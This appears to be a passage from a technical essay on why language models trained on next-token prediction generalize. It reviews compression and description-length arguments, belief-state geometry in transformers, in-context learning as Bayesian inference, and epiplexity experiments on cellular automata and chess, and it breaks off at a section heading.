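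The theoretical case for compression as an explanation goes back to the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor. It combines every predictor that a computer program can express, and gives each one a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the program in bits. A program that is one bit longer therefore gets half the weight. The probability of a text x is the weighted sum:

S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) × q(x), over all programs q

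This sum is at least as large as any single term in it. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives, for every program q:

loss of S on x ≤ loss of q on x + ℓ(q)

If a program of 10,000 bits gives the true probabilities of the text, the mixture's total loss is at most 10,000 bits higher than that program's, however long the text is. The excess is at most 0.01 bits per token over a million tokens, and at most 0.00001 over a billion. For text made of ones and zeros, Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound on the errors in the probabilities themselves. The expected sum of their squares is at most ℓ × ln 2 / 2, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, or about 3,466 here. On average, the mixture would therefore be wrong by more than 0.1 at fewer than 350,000 positions, even in an endless text.

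This explains successful prediction by showing that a preference for short programs leads to good predictions on any source that has a short program. But internet text probably has no short program, because it depends on a vast number of arbitrary facts about people and places, and the bound is only useful once the text is much longer than the program. The ideal predictor is also impossible to build, because it would have to run every program, and no general method can tell which programs will finish.

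The length of the shortest program that outputs a text is its Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable for the same reason. *The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gap between this ideal and a language model with a sequence of 74 numbers that includes three runs counting upward in equal steps. A short program for the sequence takes 320 bits. Arithmetic coding with a language model takes 416, not counting the weights, partly because it uses many bits wherever one pattern gives way to another. The paper also tests whether models can write short programs that reproduce pieces of real text, audio and DNA. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters failed 78% of the time and GPT-4o failed 40% of the time. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better, but the results show that a strong next-token predictor need not be good at finding short programs.

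Minimum description length is a more practical version of the same idea. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, describe it as choosing the model that minimises a sum of two lengths:

total length = length of the model + length of the text given the model

The second length is the loss. Storing a regularity once in the model saves bits if it helps repeatedly, while one-off details take fewer bits if left in the text. For example, a table of sums for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries of about 7.6 bits each, or nearly 10 kilobytes, and a table for numbers up to 999 takes about 1.4 megabytes. A procedure for carrying digits stays the same size. If the text contains only five sums, leaving them as they are takes the fewest bits, but if it contains millions, using the procedure takes far fewer. Here the criterion selects the solution that also works on new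 sums.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, popularised this view with his 2023 talk *An Observation on Generalization*, according to Qin and Zhang. He considered what happens when one program compresses two collections of data together. A good compressor uses patterns from the first to shorten the second, so the joint file is smaller than two separate files combined, and the difference in size measures the structure they share. If the first collection is web text and the second is exam answers, this gives a reason why learning to predict the first should help with the second. The argument is sound for an ideal compressor, but applying it to a language model requires also assuming that gradient descent comes close enough to a search over programs to find the shared structure.

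### Guarantees from short descriptions

Short descriptions also lead to guarantees for actual trained models. There are at most 2^k descriptions of k bits, so only a limited number of models have short ones. For any model chosen in advance, the chance that it does much better on the training examples than on new ones falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. Multiplying this chance by the number of candidates limits the risk that any of them is misleadingly good, including the one that training happens to pick. With m independent examples, a loss that varies over a range Δ, and a probability of at least 1 − δ that the guarantee holds, the standard result is:

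loss on new data ≤ loss on training data + Δ × √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

For a long time this kind of bound was useless for language models, because k was enormous and researchers had to count whole documents as single examples. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first bounds better than random guessing, but they had to compress their GPT-2 models so heavily that the models wrote ungrammatical text.

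Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated each token as an example, which gave them far more data. With that much data, rounding the weights of an existing model to between two and four bits each was enough to get meaningful bounds for LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters, which writes fluently. However, these bounds only limit the average loss on new next tokens drawn after each context in the training text, so they don't cover a story that nobody has written before.

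Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the bound on the same quantity and showed why it should improve for larger models. They considered models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget. The bound depends mostly on C, the length of the model's description per training token, in nats. With their round numbers of 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, C is about 1/9, and the possible gap between training loss and expected loss has four parts:

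- C times the loss of random guessing, about 1.2 nats
- a term for how much the loss varies between tokens, about 0.03
- the cost of preventing extremely confident mistakes, about 0.47
- the loss added by rounding the weights, about 0.1

As models grow, C stays constant, but the variation and the error added by rounding both fall, so the bound gets tighter. The team tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

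The four parts add up to about 1.8 nats, on top of a training loss of about 2. This guarantees that on new text the model is no more uncertain than if it were choosing among 45 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 on the training text. That is far better than random guessing among 50,000 tokens. But 1.8 nats is more than a thousand times the 0.0013 nats by which the inference in the earlier example reduced the loss, so a model could miss every such inference on new text and still stay well within the limit.

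### Whether compression explains or only describes

Arithmetic coding turns a model's predictions into a code whose length is about equal to the model's total loss, so saying that a model predicts well because it compresses well explains nothing. Explaining why a model also predicts new text well requires something besides the loss. Solomonoff's theory uses a preference for short programs, and the generalization bounds use the length of the model's description.

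The bounds don't show how a network makes its predictions, because their proof counts possible descriptions without considering what they describe. Two networks with the same compressed size and training loss get the same guarantee, even if one represents what the characters in a story know and the other relies on word associations. The guarantee also covers only average loss on text from the training distribution. Causal questions are interesting mainly where familiar correlations no longer hold, and such cases barely affect that average.

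Counting a model's size as part of the compressed length does constrain the mechanism, up to a point. If LZMA2 did as well on Chinchilla's training text as it does on Wikipedia, it would compress that text to about 1,290 gigabytes. Chinchilla's predictions would compress it to 500, which is 790 gigabytes less, and its weights take up 140 gigabytes. Memorising a passage that appears only once saves no more space than the memory takes up in the weights, so memorising such passages could account for at most 140 of those 790 gigabytes. The rest must come from regularities that Chinchilla used repeatedly. This is a strong argument against the idea that language models simply store their training text.

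Lotfi and colleagues found that as they compressed a model more heavily, it lost memorised facts faster than it lost the ability to recognise structured patterns. We would expect this if patterns take fewer bits to store than facts.

However, the regularities that Chinchilla reused could include spelling, stock phrases, website boilerplate and facts that appear on thousands of pages. The inference needed to predict one token in 1,000 would save only about 320 megabytes over Chinchilla's training text. Minimum description length favours the shortest way to achieve that saving. A general procedure would probably be shorter, but three million special cases of 100 bytes each would also fit within 320 megabytes. The penalty for length rules out a large enough table of answers, as in the addition example, but it doesn't rule out a big collection of shortcuts that work most of the time.

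A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. Switching languages changes every program's length by at most a fixed amount, which stops mattering with unlimited data but can determine which solution is shorter for a finite text. A rule that takes two lines of Python may be hard to build from transformer layers, while a rough association may be easy. The shortest program may also take far too long to run, so a later measure, epiplexity, is based on short programs that run within a fixed limit on computation.

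The most serious problem for the reply is that ordinary pretraining doesn't penalize length. The cross-entropy loss has no term for the size of the model's description, and developers fix the number of weights before training, so gradient descent never compares the lengths of two programs. Researchers computed the bounds by measuring length after training, using rounded weights. Delétang and colleagues compressed the 16-bit weights of a 38-million-parameter transformer to only 92% of their original size with gzip and 89% with LZMA2.

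The file need not include the weights. A sender and a receiver can start with identical untrained networks and train them on each token as it arrives, so that the file's length counts only the training program and the losses along the way. Delétang and colleagues note that this method compresses better than storing the weights when the network is very large. The file is then short if the network learns quickly, but again, many different mechanisms could share that property. If trained networks tend towards short, general solutions, the cause must lie in the architecture and the bias of gradient descent.

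## Tracking the hidden state of the process behind the text

The compression argument does not establish what a network must represent to predict well. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, treats text as the output of a process with hidden states. It shows that an ideal predictor must track the probability of each state. Researchers have used the theory to predict how a trained transformer's activations should be arranged, and have tested those predictions.

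### Hidden states and belief states

The theory usually describes the process as a hidden Markov model. At each step, the process emits a token and either changes state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. For ordinary text, the hidden state would include whatever affects what comes next, such as the topic, the writer's mood or where the characters are.

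A process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit has three states: about to emit the 0, about to emit the 1, and about to emit the random bit. A reader who starts at a random point gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is a 1, the process can't have been about to emit the 0. If it was about to emit the 1, this token was certain, and the random bit comes next. If it was about to emit the random bit, this token had a probability of 1/2, and the 0 comes next. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the token gives 1/3 for "random bit next" and 1/6 for "0 next". Dividing by their sum, 1/2, gives 2/3 and 1/3. The next token is therefore 0 with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

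The reader's probabilities for the hidden states are called a belief state, and "belief" means nothing more than that here. The general rule for updating a belief after seeing a token x is:

new belief = (old belief × T(x)) / (the sum of its entries)

The old belief is a row of probabilities, and T(x) is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying the old belief by T(x) and dividing the result by its sum applies Bayes' rule to each new token. In the example, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) × T(1) = (1/6, 0, 1/3), which becomes (1/3, 0, 2/3) after the division.

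| Text so far | Belief (0 next, 1 next, random bit next) | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

After either 10 or 01, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After 01, that token is a random bit and the one following it must be 0, whereas after 10 the token after next is 0 only a quarter of the time. A predictor that stored only the 50:50 forecast could not tell the two cases apart, so it would predict the token after next less accurately. An ideal predictor must therefore distinguish any two histories that imply different futures, even if those futures differ only many tokens later and the loss scores only the next token.

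This result applies directly to a recurrent network, which has to carry its memory forward from token to token, but a transformer can look back at the whole context at every position. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) calls the implication for transformers much less obvious and treats it as a hypothesis to test.

### Belief states in small transformers

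A belief about which of three states a process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. Each state is most likely to produce a different token, and the process usually stays in the same state. Different texts lead to different beliefs, and the points for these beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

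The researchers trained a small transformer on sequences from Mess3, using only the next-token loss. The network had four layers, a 64-dimensional residual stream and a ten-token context. For every possible input, they calculated the correct belief and fitted a linear probe to read it from the last layer's activations. The activations formed the predicted fractal on a two-dimensional plane within the 64 dimensions.

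The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs also reproduced it on the other 80%. A probe fitted to inputs paired with the wrong beliefs sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so it could not draw the fractal from unrelated data. However, the next-token probabilities in Mess3 determine the belief exactly, so a network that represented only those probabilities would give the same fractal.

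The team's other process distinguishes belief states from next-token forecasts, because many of its 36 belief states give the same forecast. It has five hidden states and emits two random bits followed by their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The researchers used the probe to read beliefs from the network and measured the distance between each pair. These distances matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched those between next-token forecasts with an R² of only 0.31.

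The contrast between 0.95 and 0.31 is less impressive than it looks, because the probe was fitted to the beliefs. The success of the fit matters more, since a network that kept only next-token forecasts would have lost the differences between beliefs that give the same forecast. No single layer contained the full belief geometry, so the probe needed activations from all the layers, which gave it many more numbers to work with than in Mess3. The theory allows the geometry to be spread across layers, because the last layer needs only the next-token probabilities.

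The network did not have to represent beliefs in a form that a linear probe can read. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR task perfectly without doing so. The linear form therefore reflects what gradient descent found in these experiments. The researchers did not change the activations to test whether the network used this representation.

### How attention approximates the update

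The update rule computes each belief from the one before, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a transformer with a single layer gets around this. They started from what attention can do, which is to add up contributions from earlier positions, and derived the closest match to the update rule:

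constrained belief = π + Σ (belief given token s alone − π), over all tokens s so far

Here π is the belief before seeing any text, and each term is the change that one token would make to the belief about the current state if it were the only token observed. The formula ignores how tokens combine. In the repeating process, for example, two 1s in a row prove that the next token is 0, but adding up separate corrections would not make that prediction certain.

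For Mess3, the formula predicts that a token's influence shrinks by a constant factor with each step into the past. At the setting the team examined most closely, the factor was 0.55, so a token five places back counts about a twentieth as much as the current one. The trained network's attention followed this pattern closely, whatever the tokens were. After attention, the activations formed a fractal like the predicted one, which differs from the fractal of true beliefs. The layer's other component then brought the activations close to the fractal of true beliefs.

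This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the theory also predicted the attention weights and the vectors that attention adds. The result shows how a network can compute nearly correct beliefs without applying the textbook rule, at least for a process this simple.

### Tracking several hidden states at once

A full belief state for real text would be far too large for any network. If a story leaves 100 yes-or-no questions open, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of answers, and a full belief state needs a probability for each. But if the questions are independent given the text so far, 100 probabilities are enough.

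In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers track several processes separately instead of tracking every combination of their states. They ran five small processes side by side and combined their outputs at each step into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. Tracking all the combinations would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. During training, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell to about 10, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. Larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

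A further experiment linked the processes so that tracking them separately lost some information. The networks still learned the separate representation first, even though it was somewhat less accurate, and added dimensions only later. Few things in language are fully independent, so a network that tracks the topic and the speaker separately could predict most text well but miss cases where the combination matters. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies factored representations of interacting agents and cites related work that trains transformers to predict the next latent state.

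Here the forecast of each process's next output again determined the belief about its hidden state, so the experiments can't separate beliefs from forecasts as the XOR process did. They are still good evidence that networks split a problem into parts.

### In-context learning as inference

When a language model picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, its weights don't change. An early explanation came from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They supposed that each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", and that the concept determines which hidden Markov model produces the text. Predicting a document well then requires working out its concept. Given a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, the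 model can infer that the pattern is name followed by nationality. Its forecast is an average over concepts:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Each example shifts probability towards the concepts that fit it. If there are two possible concepts, and the right one makes each example four times as likely as the other does, ten examples multiply the odds in its favour by about a million.

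Real prompts complicate this because they join examples in ways that ordinary text rarely does. A biography, for instance, rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model still reaches the best possible answer as the number of examples grows, as long as each example carries more information about the concept than the odd format obscures. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that this distribution includes the prompt's concept. In experiments on artificial data, both transformers and an older type of recurrent network learned in context, and the concepts in the training data were crucial to this ability. Larger models also learned better in context even when their training loss was the same, which the theory doesn't explain.

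*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general derivation that doesn't rely on concepts. If the statistics of a process don't depend on the position in the text, more context can't make the next token less predictable on average. In the repeating process, the entropy of the first token is 1 bit. It falls to about 0.92 bits for the second token, 0.67 for the third and 0.33 for the fourth, after which the preceding text always determines the state. A model that minimises the loss must match these values at every position, so its errors fall as the context grows.

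This is a proof, but it defines in-context learning broadly, as any fall in loss with more context. The result is more interesting when each document comes from one of many sources. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sequences that each mentioned either Mr Dursley or Mr Wonka, never both. The networks' predictions of the name were uncertain at first and confident once it had appeared. The networks learned this quite suddenly during training, as language models do when they develop induction heads. These are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

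In another experiment, each sequence recorded the tosses of one of many coins with different biases. With a large number of coins, the theory predicts that the average excess loss after ℓ tosses is about 1/(2ℓ) nats, so doubling the context halves it. The results matched this prediction and also confirmed that the loss on a fair coin rises at first, because the first few tosses usually make a coin look biased.

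All of this concerns text from the training distribution. Riechers and colleagues leave aside tasks unlike anything in training, the cases that make in-context learning seem surprising. Evidence also suggests that language models depart from Bayesian inference. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal its expected future forecast. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study in which language models violated this condition. The Bayesian account may still be a good approximation, but a proof about perfect predictors can't show how closely a real model follows it.

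### From toy processes to real text

The processes in the 2024 experiments had three to five states and two or three possible tokens, and the researchers knew every transition probability. Nobody knows the hidden states of internet text, or even how many there are, so nobody can calculate the correct belief about them and compare it with a model's activations.

The theory applies to such text in principle, because a hidden Markov model with enough states, possibly infinitely many, can describe any distribution over sequences. But because this is true of any distribution, knowing that text can be described with hidden states doesn't reveal what they are. Infinitely many such models can produce the same text, and the theory uses the states that matter for predicting later text. A character's secret plan is part of the state only to the extent that it changes what is likely to appear later.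 An ideal predictor must track every plan that does, but a real model can miss many of them with almost no increase in its average loss.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on six openly available language models. Each was given 20,000-token strings of the letters F, Q and V, generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Thirty of these processes were new, so they are unlikely to have been in the language models' training data. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. After that, linear probes could read the correct beliefs from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 across models and processes.

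For two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered more about the beliefs than the true next-token probabilities contain. For Mess3, one of the other two, the beliefs and the next-token probabilities are equivalent. The high R² values call for some caution, because the same probing method also scored surprisingly well for several families when the team fed the models text in which each token depended little or not at all on earlier ones. Scores were higher for the full processes in most cases.

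The team also replaced the beliefs in the activations over the last ten tokens. Doing this in the last third of the layers shifted the models' predictions to match the new beliefs, while inserting random beliefs did not move them towards the same target. The models therefore use this part of their activations. But a belief includes the next-token forecast, so changing the forecast alone could have produced the effect. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the information in a belief affects later predictions.

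In *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), a small Llama model inferred the average and spread of a list of random numbers. Its activations lay on curved surfaces corresponding to these two quantities. When the average jumped from 300 to 700, the model's forecast moved quickly to the new average but stayed too spread out for about 300 more numbers. Moving the activations in a straight line towards a new average also distorted the spread, while moving them along the curve mostly preserved it. Both studies show that models pretrained on text can track hidden quantities in unfamiliar sequences, but they used strings of letters and numbers, which are far simpler than prose.

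In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a hidden variable to text that was closer to ordinary prose. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed the model's activations in one of eight directions. The hidden variable was the active direction, which usually stayed the same from one token to the next and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on 400,000 of these short documents. A probe on the new transformer identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the writing model.

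The R² for the full belief was 0.49, but a control model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, instead of moving around the ring, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the result therefore comes from the model having learned what text written under each direction looks like, and only a small part from it having learned how the direction changes. Jerpelea also did not test whether altering the representation changes the model's predictions.

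*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched an existing language model, Gemma-2-9B, using ordinary web text. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Levinson grouped related features and looked for groups whose activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, which is the kind of shape that beliefs about a few hidden states would form. Thirteen groups looked promising. In five, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of the three random control groups passed this test in the reported results, although a table caption says that one did.

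One of the five groups appeared to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person, and pushing the activations towards a corner sometimes changed the continuation to match. Its steering score was 0.419, but a random group scored 0.358. It also passed the prediction test only near the corners, where the model would be almost certain of the state. Between the corners, where a belief state should represent uncertainty, a single feature predicted better. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and says confirming it would take a dataset of natural text in which the hidden states are known.

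## Why a predictor with limited computation learns more than the generator contains

In a murder mystery, the hidden state includes the murderer's identity. An author can choose the murderer first and then write clues to fit, without having to work out who did it. A reader who wants to predict the name before the detective announces it has to infer it from the clues. Ilya Sutskever gave this example in 2019, and Finzi and colleagues use it to illustrate a gap between generating data and predicting them.

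The gap exists because the two tasks run in opposite directions. Suppose an author picks culprit c with probability P(c), then writes a text that has probability P(text | c). By Bayes' rule, the reader's probability for each suspect is:

P(c | text) = P(c) × P(text | c) / Σ P(c′) × P(text | c′), over all suspects c′

A mystery writer chooses the culprit and writes one book. The reader has to compare how well the text fits each combination of suspect and other facts the writer decided in advance, such as whether the butler was lying.

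Sutskever has since made broader claims. In a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he said that a network that learns to predict the next word accurately across many internet texts is learning a world model. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he disputed the idea that next-token prediction can only match human performance. The murder mystery supports the narrower claim that good prediction can require an inference the writer never made, so the loss can reward reasoning that goes beyond the writer's own.

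But a model can also improve its guesses by learning that the culprit is rarely the first suspect. Solving the case would barely lower the model's average loss.

With unlimited computation, a program that predicts text need only be slightly longer than the program that generates it. The predictor can run the generator on every possible input, keep the runs that match the text so far, and predict from what those runs produce next. A predictor with limited time can't do this and needs another method, which may require a much longer program.

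### Separating structure from randomness

Finzi and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. They consider every program that can both sample from a distribution and calculate the probability of any given dataset within a time limit T. From these, they choose the program P* that minimises its own length plus the expected code length of the data X:

P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

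epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy come from minimum description length with a time limit on the program. Epiplexity measures the structure that the best program stores, and time-bounded entropy measures what that program still cannot predict. Fair coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

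The time limit matters for pseudorandom numbers, which have little ordinary entropy but which no efficient program can distinguish from random ones. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for programs that run in polynomial time, n pseudorandom bits have a time-bounded entropy close to n and an epiplexity close to a constant.

In mathematics, for example, the time limit adds structure instead. Suhas Kotha's blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* considers all the theorems that Lean, a proof-checking program, accepts. A short program could list every possible string and keep the ones that pass the check, so the theorems have little structure under a theory that ignores running time. But that program would take extremely long to produce anything interesting. A faster one would probably have to store reusable pieces of mathematics, which would make it longer.

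The proven results are much weaker than these examples suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some datasets grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. For a trillion bits of data, that logarithm is only about 40. They also think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the best predictor can be than the generator, but they don't prove it. The evidence that prediction can require much more than generation therefore comes from experiments.

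### The area under the loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers train transformers and estimate how much information each has absorbed. Counting the bits in the weights would give far too high a figure for a large network that has seen little data. The simplest alternative builds on the compression method in which sender and receiver train identical networks as the tokens arrive. The receiver ends up with both the data and the trained network, at a cost equal to the losses along the way. Subtracting the cost of the same data under the final network leaves an estimate for the network alone:

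|P| ≈ Σ (loss on token i when the network first sees it − final network's loss on token i)

This is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens and then stays level, the area is 3.5 million bits. The area is zero for random data, where the loss never falls, and small for simple data, where the loss drops almost at once.

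If the Chinchilla formula also described the loss during a single run, its corrected constants would put the area for Chinchilla's training text at about 11 gigabytes. Learned structure would then make up roughly 2% of the total code length, and the rest would be the data encoded using the trained model.

Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why the method is not rigorous. First, both quantities in the subtraction are upper limits on the length of the shortest possible code, and the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit itself. Second, even if it were, the argument would show only that a program of the estimated length exists, not that it runs within the time limit. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) add in *Requential Coding* that the subtraction doesn't produce a code that could be used to rebuild the network.

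Finzi and colleagues' alternative method gives an exact code for the trained network. A student network proposes its own training samples, and a teacher network, usually trained on real data, picks which ones the student should learn from. The code records only the picks, which take few bits when the student already resembles the teacher. On average, each step takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the two networks. They found that this method usually takes 2 to 10 times as long as estimating from the loss curve, and that the loss-curve estimates are typically several times larger, although the two methods tend to rank datasets in a similar order. Even an exact code for one network doesn't determine the epiplexity of its data, because a better program might divide the total bits differently between structure and randomness.

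### Three short rules

The first experiments used cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are either on or off, and a fixed rule determines a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues gave transformers a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later.

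| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Makes no progress | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy to predict because each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state. After 48 steps, the row is the original pattern moved 48 places to the right. Rule 30 produces patterns that look random, while rule 54 produces a mixture of order and disorder. The three programs are equally short and take the same time to run, so neither length nor running time explains why the networks learned so much more from rule 54.

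However, these results don't match the formal definition. An ordinary program could apply any of the rules 48 times with 3,072 cell updates, far fewer operations than even the smallest of the transformers needs to process the row. This program would be short and make no mistakes, so all three datasets should have almost no epiplexity and no time-bounded entropy given the starting row. The experiment measured what transformers learn through gradient descent, not what the best program could do in the same time.

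Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture among their sources of error and expect its effect to be minor in most cases, but it can't be minor here. They also mention that one could define the measure for a particular architecture and training method. That version fits the experiment better and is more relevant to language models, which have to be transformers that training can produce.

### Inferring what the generator already knew

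Two experiments have the same structure as the murder mystery. In the first, the generator picked 32 random bits and applied rule 30 four times. The transformer received all but the first h of the starting bits and had to predict the resulting row cell by cell. The hidden bits correspond to the culprit, and each new cell corresponds to a clue.

With three hidden bits, there are eight possible starting rows. A predictor could run the rule on all eight, use the results to predict the first cells, and discard each starting row whose result doesn't match a cell it sees. Once only one starting row remains, the predictor can predict the remaining cells with certainty. The total loss can't fall below the uncertainty about the hidden bits, which is h bits when different starting rows lead to different results.

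The networks reached this minimum for every value of h tested, from 0 to 5, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h. We would expect this growth if they tried all 2^h candidates, but the researchers inferred that strategy from the loss curves and did not examine the networks' internals. Measured epiplexity also rose with h. The generator had the whole starting row, so it never eliminated candidates.

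When predicting text takes much more computation than generating it, training may still fail to teach a network to predict it well. The computation needed to infer the hidden bits grows exponentially with their number, so adding 25 would multiply it by about 33 million. A network trained on that larger problem would almost certainly never learn the inference, and its loss would stay high.

The second experiment had a solution that took less computation. For each sequence, the generator made a random table of the probabilities of the next symbol after each of eight symbols, then used it to produce 512 symbols. The transformer received the table with the entries for h of the eight symbols removed. If the entries for A were missing, the transformer could still estimate them from the symbols that had followed A so far.

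When only some entries were missing, the best possible predictor had to use the table where it could and count earlier transitions elsewhere. The transformers' final loss matched the theoretical minimum for using both methods. They first learned to read the table, handling the gaps using only how common each symbol was, and later learned to count transitions. Epiplexity was higher in these mixed cases than when the whole table was visible or hidden, since each of those cases requires only one method.

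This is the clearest evidence that a predictor can learn a method the generator doesn't use, because the generator looked up probabilities and never estimated them from the sequence. The loss also supports this conclusion without a probe, since a model that only read the visible entries and knew how common each symbol is would have had a measurably higher loss. However, counting which symbols follow A is a simple kind of in-context learning, and much easier than inferring a murderer's identity from an alibi.

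### Patterns as a substitute for simulation

A predictor may also need concepts that appear nowhere in the generating rules. In Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, the rules involve only cells and their neighbours. Yet some groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they travel across the grid. An observer who can't run the rules for long enough can still predict a lot by learning to recognise gliders and remembering what happens when they collide. These facts take more space to write down than the rules do.

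Finzi and colleagues tested this with rule 54, which also produces moving patterns. Some transformers had to predict the row 64 steps ahead directly. Others wrote out the row after every four steps, which made each prediction easier but the sequence 16 times as long. The researchers counted these extra rows toward both computing time and code length.

At small computing budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and both total description length and epiplexity dropped sharply. This is probably because these networks had learned the short rule and were applying it repeatedly, while the direct networks had needed a growing collection of facts about patterns. Writing out only 2, 4 or 8 rows gave no advantage.

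The result shows that more computation can lead a predictor to learn less. Finzi and colleagues think this is uncommon, and they expect models of natural data to keep finding more structure as computation increases within realistic budgets. No such budget would let a model simulate the physics behind a newspaper article, for example.

Similar reasoning might explain agent modelling. A model that can't simulate a character's brain might predict well by keeping track of what the character knows and wants, much as an observer of the Game of Life keeps track of gliders. The experiment contains no agents, so it doesn't test this explanation. The evidence that the networks learned about moving patterns is also indirect, since it comes from description lengths and not from probes or interventions.

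### Chess games in two orders

The order of the data can also determine how much inference prediction takes. Given two prime numbers, anyone can multiply them, but it is much harder to recover them from their product. In ordinary information theory, the order makes no difference to the total. For a chess game and its final position, for instance:

P(moves) × P(board | moves) = P(board) × P(moves | board)

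The minimum total loss is therefore the same whether the text gives the moves or the board first. With limited computation, the two orders can have different minimum losses. Finzi and colleagues prove that they do for one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that give every input a different output.

They then trained transformers with between 1 million and 160 million parameters on chess games from Lichess. In one version, the moves came first and the final board followed, so predicting the board only required keeping track of the pieces. In the other, the board came first, and the model had to predict a series of moves that would lead to it. With enough computation, the board-first models had higher loss and higher epiplexity. The difference disappeared at small compute budgets, where the models probably learned only surface patterns common to both orders.

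The researchers fine-tuned a 10-million-parameter model of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two models were about equally accurate on difficult chess puzzles. The other task was to judge how far ahead one side was by choosing among nine ranges of chess engine scores, and the board-first model did clearly better on it. The model with the higher training loss therefore transferred better. Finzi and colleagues suggest that working backwards from a board forced that model to represent positions in more detail.

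A simpler possible explanation is that the evaluation task's format favoured the board-first model. The task began with a board, as that model's training data did, whereas the moves-first model had only seen a board after a full list of moves. The puzzles consisted of moves, which was closer to the moves-first model's training data, but the board-first model still did about as well on them. This counts somewhat in favour of the original explanation. A fairer test would present each task in both formats, or probe the two models for facts about the position.

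### Text, chess and images

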